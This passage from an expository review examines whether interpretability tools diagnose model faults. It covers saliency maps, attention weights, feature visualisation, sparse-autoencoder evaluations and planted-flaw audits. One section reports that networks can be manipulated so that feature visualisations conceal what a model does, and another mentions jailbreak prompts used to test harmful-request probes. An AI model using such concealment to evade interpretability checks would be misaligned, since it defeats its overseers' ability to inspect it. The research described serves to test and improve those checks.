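A diagnostic tool must be sensitive to the model, since an explanation that would be the same for any network cannot identify what is wrong with a particular one. But sensitivity is far from sufficient. Suppose a tool uses a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and displays the resulting noise. Changing one weight changes the whole picture, so the tool would pass the weight test and the label test with nearly perfect scores, yet nobody could learn anything from it.

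Researchers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a small modification in which the map takes account of the gradients for every label, and the labels compete for each pixel. With this change, LRP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input both passed. The paper suggests that the maps are "possibly" better too, because the competition removes irrelevant pixels, but passing the checks cannot establish this. A developer needs to know whether the map would reveal that a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong thing. A comparison with a random network cannot test this because it includes no such fault. Researchers have to introduce one, as later studies of image classifiers did.

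### Attention weights

Many language models include an attention mechanism, which weights each word by how much it contributes to the next step of the calculation. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they are easy to display as a heat map over the text. By 2019, researchers often presented these heat maps as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classifiers and question-answering models of a kind that was then common. The network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector *h*<sub>t</sub> for each word *t*. It then forms the weighted sum

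*h*<sub>α</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t</sub>,

where α<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight, and calculates its answer from *h*<sub>α</sub>. In one negative film review, most of the attention fell on the word "waste", as a reader would hope. But Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on the word "was", that gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

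"Attention is not Explanation" first tests whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient or the change in the output when the word is deleted. For a recurrent network, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. For a much simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The likely reason for the difference is that the recurrent network's internal state at each word, *h*<sub>t</sub>, already contains information from the surrounding words, so a large attention weight at a word such as "waste" does not mean that the word itself determined the output.

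They then shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had received most of the attention. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). For many texts, they found weights that were nearly as different as the measure allows. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving the attention changed the output, presumably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

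Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the weak correlations but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model and adjusted them separately for each text, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. A review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is no surprise that they found alternatives.

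Some of the datasets were also poorly suited to testing attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the classifiers with every word fixed at the same weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model barely needs its attention mechanism, shuffling the weights will have little effect, and we can't draw conclusions from this about models that do need it. They also trained eight copies of the standard model from different random starting points. On the diabetes task, the copies' attention weights already differed considerably for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights seem less remarkable.

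The most useful test in "Attention is not not Explanation" supplies a model's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark words that matter, they should improve the simpler model's predictions.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
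| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The figures are F1 scores. The original attention weights helped on all four tasks, so they do contain information about which words matter. The last row comes from a fairer version of the search for alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model *a* to match the predictions of the original *b* while attending to different words, by minimising

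TVD(*ŷ*<sub>a</sub>, *ŷ*<sub>b</sub>) − λ KL(α<sub>a</sub> ‖ α<sub>b</sub>),

where TVD measures the distance between the predictions, KL the divergence between the attention weights, and λ how much the divergence counts. These weights were usually a poor guide for the simpler model, although on the anaemia task they worked as well as the originals.

Yet one of the second models scored 0.906 on long film reviews, against the original's 0.902, while attending to substantially different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model links its input to its answer. But they argue that attention may still provide a plausible explanation, which only has to make sense to a person.

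A diagnosis makes a claim about a cause, so it needs faithfulness. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest. A developer can use attention to choose which words to investigate, but to find out whether "waste" produced the verdict, they still have to delete the word and run the model again, which is a black-box experiment.

The dispute concerned an older type of network, whereas modern language models stack many layers of attention. In *LLMs Explain't*, published in January 2026, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues set out to use attention to study how these models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They gave up because each layer mixes information from different positions. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "dog" was far from the vector for that word, so a line between two words in an attention diagram may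 not show a connection between those words. They also shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise, and report that the diagrams still looked linguistically sensible. This resembles the X-ray result, but they give no measurement of how sensible the diagrams looked, so it is an observation rather than a test.

The paper's other experiment calls for more caution. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained small models to predict human descriptions of a concept, such as what it looks like or what category it belongs to, from a language model's vector for the word. Their results do not support their claim that shuffled descriptions were nearly as predictable as real ones. On one standard dataset, the score was 0.25 for real descriptions, 0.10 for shuffled ones and 0.01 for pure noise. The shuffled score shows that some of the success comes from the structure of the data, but most of it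 depends on the descriptions' meaning. Replacing the correct categories with random ones, while leaving the other descriptions unchanged, lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

### Feature visualisations

Researchers use artificial images from feature visualisation to infer how a unit responds to photographs. This inference is valid only if the unit processes both kinds of image similarly, which the method does not guarantee.

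In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisation can fail completely. They manipulated networks so that the visualisations displayed patterns unrelated to how the networks handle ordinary images. This is possible because the optimisation produces images unlike any photograph, and a network's behaviour on those images can be changed without changing its behaviour on photographs. Someone could use this to hide what a model does. The demonstration does not establish how often visualisations mislead in networks that nobody has tampered with.

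In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied ordinary networks with more than 1,900 participants. They chose 767 units at random from nine image models, which removes the usual worry about hand-picked neurons. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The example images were feature visualisations for some participants and real photographs for others.

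Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with feature visualisations on every model for which the researchers tried both. The researchers left one type of network out of this comparison because there is no accepted way to make visualisations for it. The comparison favours photographs to some extent, since the questions were about photographs too, but nearly everything people want to know about these models also concerns photographs. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

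Even the 80% came from easy questions. Each one used two photographs from a very large collection, one among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least. Performance fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme pairs.

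## Sparse autoencoders compared with random and simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields tens of thousands of features, which researchers cannot check directly because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. They rely instead on indirect scores, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations or how well a language model can describe its features. In 2025 and 2026, two groups tested whether features that depended little on learning would score as well as ordinary SAE features, much as an earlier team had tested saliency maps in 2018. Other researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods for the same tasks.

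### What the training rewards

An SAE has two parts. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b*. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, so most entries of *z* are zero for any input. Each nonzero entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction, *d*<sub>j</sub>. When the encoder activates a feature, the decoder adds that feature's direction, scaled by its strength, to the reconstruction.

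The usual training loss is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z* for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU removes any entry below a threshold learned for that feature.

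This loss does not depend on whether the model uses the features, and it does not determine a unique set of them. For example, replacing a feature of strength 2 with two copies of strength 1 each leaves both the penalty and the reconstruction unchanged.

Researchers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance,

1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖²,

where *x̄* is the average activation and E an average over the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always produced the average activation would score 0.

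### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was active whenever the model encountered a mention or a picture of the bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). When users asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

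The edit is simple. The researcher fixes the strength of feature *f* at a high value α, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The terms for all the other features cancel, which leaves

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + (α − *z*<sub>f</sub>)*d*<sub>f</sub>.

So the activation changes only along one direction. Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" and emphasised that it was neither an instruction to the model nor extra training. But a one-line instruction to mention the bridge in every answer might have had much the same effect.

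### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model. For the second and third, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but the third kept its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). The fourth was the model before training. The fifth kept its trained weights but received a fresh random vector for every token, so its input was noise. Heap and colleagues expected the fifth version to score no better than chance.

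They picked 100 features at random from each SAE, which rules out cherry-picking. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each feature. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicted from the description alone whether those tokens activate the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

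For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version that processed noise stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which makes the score less useful for large models.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the many things that text can be about. Suppose that the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* records the few things present and *D* gives each of them a direction. A layer that multiplies by random weights *W* then produces

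*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The same few features are present and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can find them again. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear steps may even make the data sparser, but they do not settle whether this added sparsity or the sparsity already in the data explains the result for language models.

The features themselves were different. In the random versions of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "small", another on "tasks", and another on the fragment "lat", wherever it occurred. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

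*H* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>t</sub>,

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters. In the random models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

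High entropy does not guarantee quality, since the version that processed noise also had high entropy. But only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. The interpretation score did not reflect this difference between the SAEs, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing the models learned.

An average score can also be high when the features most active on ordinary text are meaningless. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which most features are easy to describe because each recognises one particular pair of tokens, while a few unintelligible features do nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

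### Recovering 3,200 known features

Random networks can reveal that a score is too generous, but they can't show how many real features an SAE has missed. For that, researchers need data whose features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions *f*<sub>i</sub>:

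*x* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *b*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage nobody has with a real model. They then found the SAE direction closest to each true feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

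In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges features in a hierarchy) recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a match with a similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic setting, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, almost entirely the most common ones. An SAE loses very little accuracy by ignoring a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations. This bias is awkward for an investigator, because the cause of an odd failure may well be rare.

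TopK's near-perfect result in the easier setting shows that the task was possible there, but nobody knows how many features a perfect method could have recovered in the harder one. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a separate benchmark with correlated features and again found TopK ahead. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 80%, but the average similarity between a true feature and its best match was only 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

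### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parameters fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions while the encoder learns as usual. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights while the decoder learns, so chance largely determines when each feature is active, although training still sets the thresholds. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

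They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 features in each SAE. One test scored automated descriptions of the features. Another, probing, measured how well the single most relevant feature could classify texts, for example by sentiment. A third, editing, swapped feature values between two inputs. For example, after an edit that transfers Tokyo's country to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

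The headline results are very close. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability where trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different versions. The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder and the other two to the soft-frozen one, as the fuller results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five features | Editing |
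|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single random version comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. The soft-frozen version, for example, scored 0.126 lower when the probe could use five features. Across three experimental setups (two layers of Gemma and one of a larger Llama model), trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per version, the comparisons may also have missed some real differences. Many of these results are close, but Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they write that the random versions "match" trained SAEs.

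An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would get no credit for the intended fact and full credit for leaving the others unchanged. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, only slightly above that, while the trained SAE scored well above it. At a later layer of the same model, even the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so the test could hardly have separated good features from bad ones there.

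### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The strongest results come from the soft-frozen version, so a lot depends on how much it could learn. A direction of length one with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start *r* has the form

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *u* is a direction perpendicular to *r* that training is free to choose. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any concept that training favours, some thirty times the level expected by chance.

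Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has a less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions. The calculation concerns exact matches, which are indeed practically impossible. But a learned component of 0.6 is too large to count as one of the "vanishingly small adjustments" to which they attribute the good scores.

They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.9 the editing score was 0.712, and with 0.95 it was 0.681. At 0.95 the learned component can still be as large as 0.31. When they fixed the same kind of random directions completely, the score fell to 0.562, a much bigger drop than all the earlier tightening had caused. This suggests that the small learned component contributed substantially to the editing score. The single-feature probing score hardly depended on the limit, which better supports their view that the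 test is uninformative.

A frozen decoder is also a weak control for some of these scores. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with random decoder directions and a trained encoder has still learned when to activate its features. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and its results are more mixed. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. That share is well below a trained SAE's, but it still includes more than enough interpretable features to use as examples in a paper.

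Another way to check the directions is to train an SAE twice from different random starts and compare the results. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can seem to level off while the directions from separate runs agree barely more than those of random dictionaries. Longer training improves the agreement.

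Because the controls score nearly as well as trained SAEs, high scores are not enough to validate an SAE's features. This doesn't show that the features are useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

Methods that learn a causal intervention can have the same problem. If part of a model's activation holds the inner sum while the model computes 4 × (1 + 2), replacing that part with its counterpart from 5 × (3 + 4) should change the answer from 12 to 28. Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the activation to swap so that the model gives such answers. There are so many possible directions that it can find some that work even in a random network. The proposed remedy is to test the intervention on new cases, where interventions learned on random networks tend to fail. This precaution is sensible but incomplete,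 because researchers have proved that very flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any structure in a network.

### AxBench and the missing comparison with prompting

Whether SAE features are useful is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing SAEs with other methods on a specific task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with prompting, fine-tuning and several simple methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It used two Gemma models and took 500 concepts for each task from the published labels of SAE features. This somewhat favored SAEs, since every concept supposedly had its own feature.

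The simplest competitor, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

*w* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻).

A large value of *h* · *w* indicates that the concept is present, and adding a multiple of *w* to the model's activations steers the model towards it. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, which a language model wrote at very little cost. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a relevant word in a different sense.

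For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the user's instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A Golden Gate Claude that wrote beautifully about the bridge and ignored the question would get nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
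|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The ordinary SAE did badly on both tasks. But choosing the feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the features' automated descriptions, rather than the features themselves, caused much of the poor performance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such descriptions tend to favour single tokens over broader ideas. Even so, a program that only counted words, without using the model's internals, did about as well as the better-chosen feature.

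Better labels led to better-chosen features, but these scored slightly lower at steering than the earlier ones. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. So when diagnosing a model, a feature that reliably accompanies a failure may not be a good way to change it.

### The 2026 reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For example, a feature became a candidate for the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom active in other posts. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features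 that a separate measure suggested would steer poorly, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They tested the pairs on Gemma-2-9B with topics from eleven sites, including cooking, law and physics. They developed the method on one layer and tested whether it carried over to a held-out layer. On several sites, steering with the chosen features scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*. This was much better than the original SAE result but worse than prompting.

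When they dropped the measure that predicted steering ability and selected features only by how well each feature's activity matched the tags, performance fell only modestly. When outputs were scored only on whether they included the concept, most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared. So these features tended to cause the model to write about the topics their labels named, which makes it hard to dismiss the labels as an accident of the data.

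The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, where it was tested on different concepts at different layers. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, possibly because labels such as "baseball" are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too. *AxBench* starts with a concept and looks for a matching feature, while the new method starts with a large pool of features and tags and keeps the best-matching pairs. An investigator who needs a feature for one particular failure also has to start with the concept.

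Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they chose a steering strength for each feature and that *AxBench* used the same strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept, so this probably does not explain the difference in results. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering for everyday use. They describe it as a controlled form of damage to the model, and think it is more valuable as a way for researchers to check what a feature does.

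### Probes for 113 tasks

A good set of features might still help someone train a detector, especially when examples are few or unreliable, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to fit accidental patterns in the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

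For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression. A practitioner would try several methods and keep the one that did best on a validation set, so the researchers did the same, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. The difference in performance on fresh test data directly measures the uplift from adding SAE probes.

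With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score when it does well on the validation data by luck. The researchers then tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples or with only 5% of examples in one class. SAE probes still did not improve the average score, though the procedure sometimes chose them for as many as 40 tasks. SAE probes also did not beat logistic regression on average in a separate comparison with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

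They also did worse on most of the tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. One such task was to detect the phrase "living room" when the test data was in a different language. A language model described one of the SAE's features as mentions of living rooms. Other features seemed irrelevant, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024, a small gain given that the task seemed well suited to it.

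These findings were more negative than the team's earlier ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. This warning is consistent with the results on artificial features.

### Detecting harmful requests, and a question mark

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, a task with an obvious safety use. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 of a different kind for testing. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) and alarming text with a harmless purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capital letters.

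An ordinary linear probe had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

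Part of the reason was that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They offer other possible reasons, including that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and say they can't tell how much each contributes.

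The team gave SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere, but it remained interested in using SAEs to explore mysterious failures. AxBench and the probing studies are a poor test of that use because their researchers always began with a concept or a label. Later studies have tried SAEs in audits, where investigators do not know in advance what to look for.

Google DeepMind had one success with SAEs when it wasn't looking for anything specific. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while every harmful one was an instruction. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before running its comparison,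 so the linear probe that beat the SAE had already benefited from this finding.

This is a real diagnosis of a flaw in a dataset, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

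## Planted flaws in image classifiers

A randomised control contains no specific fault for an interpretability tool to reveal, so in 2020 several groups began training image classifiers with faults they chose and checking whether the tools exposed them. Some groups scored the tools' output against the known fault, and others asked people to use the output.

In September 2020, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used planted triggers to mark saliency maps right or wrong. They trained 36 classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever a small pattern, such as a grey square, appeared in the image. The square causes the error, so a good map should mark the square. They drew a box *B*′ around the region that a map marked and compared it with the true box *B*:

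|*B* ∩ *B*′| / |*B* ∪ *B*′|,

which is 1 for a perfect match. They also restored the original pixels inside *B*′ and checked whether the right answer came back. For one network with a large square in the corner, this corrected between 24% and 64% of images, depending on the method. Only one of the seven methods uncovered whole triggers.

### Would you sell this dog classifier?

Two months later, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorted bugs by where they occur. A data bug is in the training examples, such as a wrong label or a misleading background. A model bug is in the weights, such as a layer reset by a programming error. A test-time bug is in the input, such as a picture of a dog breed the model never learned.

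To create one data bug, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. Most of the 15 saliency methods marked the background. Maps from 13 of the methods had a structural similarity of between 0.44 and 0.70 to an ideal map that covered only the background. Scores were higher (0.78 to 0.98) against a looser target, but the researchers built that target from the method's own map of the empty background, so these scores partly measured whether the method was consistent with itself.

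The maps were much less helpful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a model trained on the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly have picked out the bad examples by eye. For model bugs, the results were largely the same as in the earlier randomisation tests.

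The researchers then recruited 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, through a university mailing list. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs along with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale.

Participants firmly rejected models with random training labels, a reset top layer or unfamiliar breeds, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds tested the maps better, because the researchers showed it dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions presumably looked fine. With plain gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the background-reliant one. With integrated gradients, the background-reliant model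 scored slightly higher than the normal one, at 3.05 against 2.81.

Some maps made people suspicious, though Adebayo and colleagues stress that many participants remained unsure. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it is impossible to calculate how much the maps helped. The researchers also note that people may rely less on predictions when, unlike most people looking at dogs, they cannot recognise the right answer themselves.

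### Cues that nobody has mentioned

A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on the background knows where to look on a map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't already suspect a particular spurious cue. A spurious cue is something in the training images that predicts the label but has no real connection to it. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images. The tasks were judging age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

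They first checked that each model had learned the cue. For a cue *c* that goes with class *j*, they measured

Pr[*f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*],

the chance that adding the cue changes the model's answer to *j*. They called a model spurious if this exceeded 0.85, and normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the spurious model's saliency maps resembled an ideal map of the tag fairly well, with similarities between 0.65 and 0.81. But the normal model's maps also had similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. A developer could therefore have wrongly concluded that the normal model was using the tag. For the blurred background, even the spurious model's maps had similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21.

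To imitate a user who does not know about the tag, the researchers compared the two models' maps of ordinary X-rays without the tag. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both models (0.75), so the user would have noticed little wrong. The other three methods gave clearly different maps (0.35 to 0.39), but a difference between two maps of a hand would not lead the user to suspect a hospital tag.

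The study also covered two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a hospital tag only if the user thinks to collect pictures of tags. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a particular prediction. If the test image has a tag, the top-ranked images tend to have one too, but the user must first choose a tagged image.

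In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. This time they included people who saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
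| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a gradient map averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user is unaware of the cue. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, which lowered the unaware group's rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model at 4. But a rating of 3 means undecided, so it does not show that anyone had identified the flaw. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a reply from later that year, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

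### Do abnormal models produce abnormal pictures?

User studies are slow, and each covers only a few faults. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, replaced the user with a calculation, which let them test 24 abnormal models. They also trained 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. For a given photograph, let *z* be a tool's picture for the abnormal model and *z*₁, …, *z*₁₂ its pictures for the normal ones. The anomaly score is

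*A* = mean<sub>i</sub> *d*(*z*, *z*<sub>i</sub>) / mean<sub>i<j</sub> *d*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>j</sub>),

where *d* is a measure of visual difference designed to match human judgement. A score well above 1 means that the abnormal model's picture stands out from the normal variation. They averaged the scores over 50 photographs and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal model.

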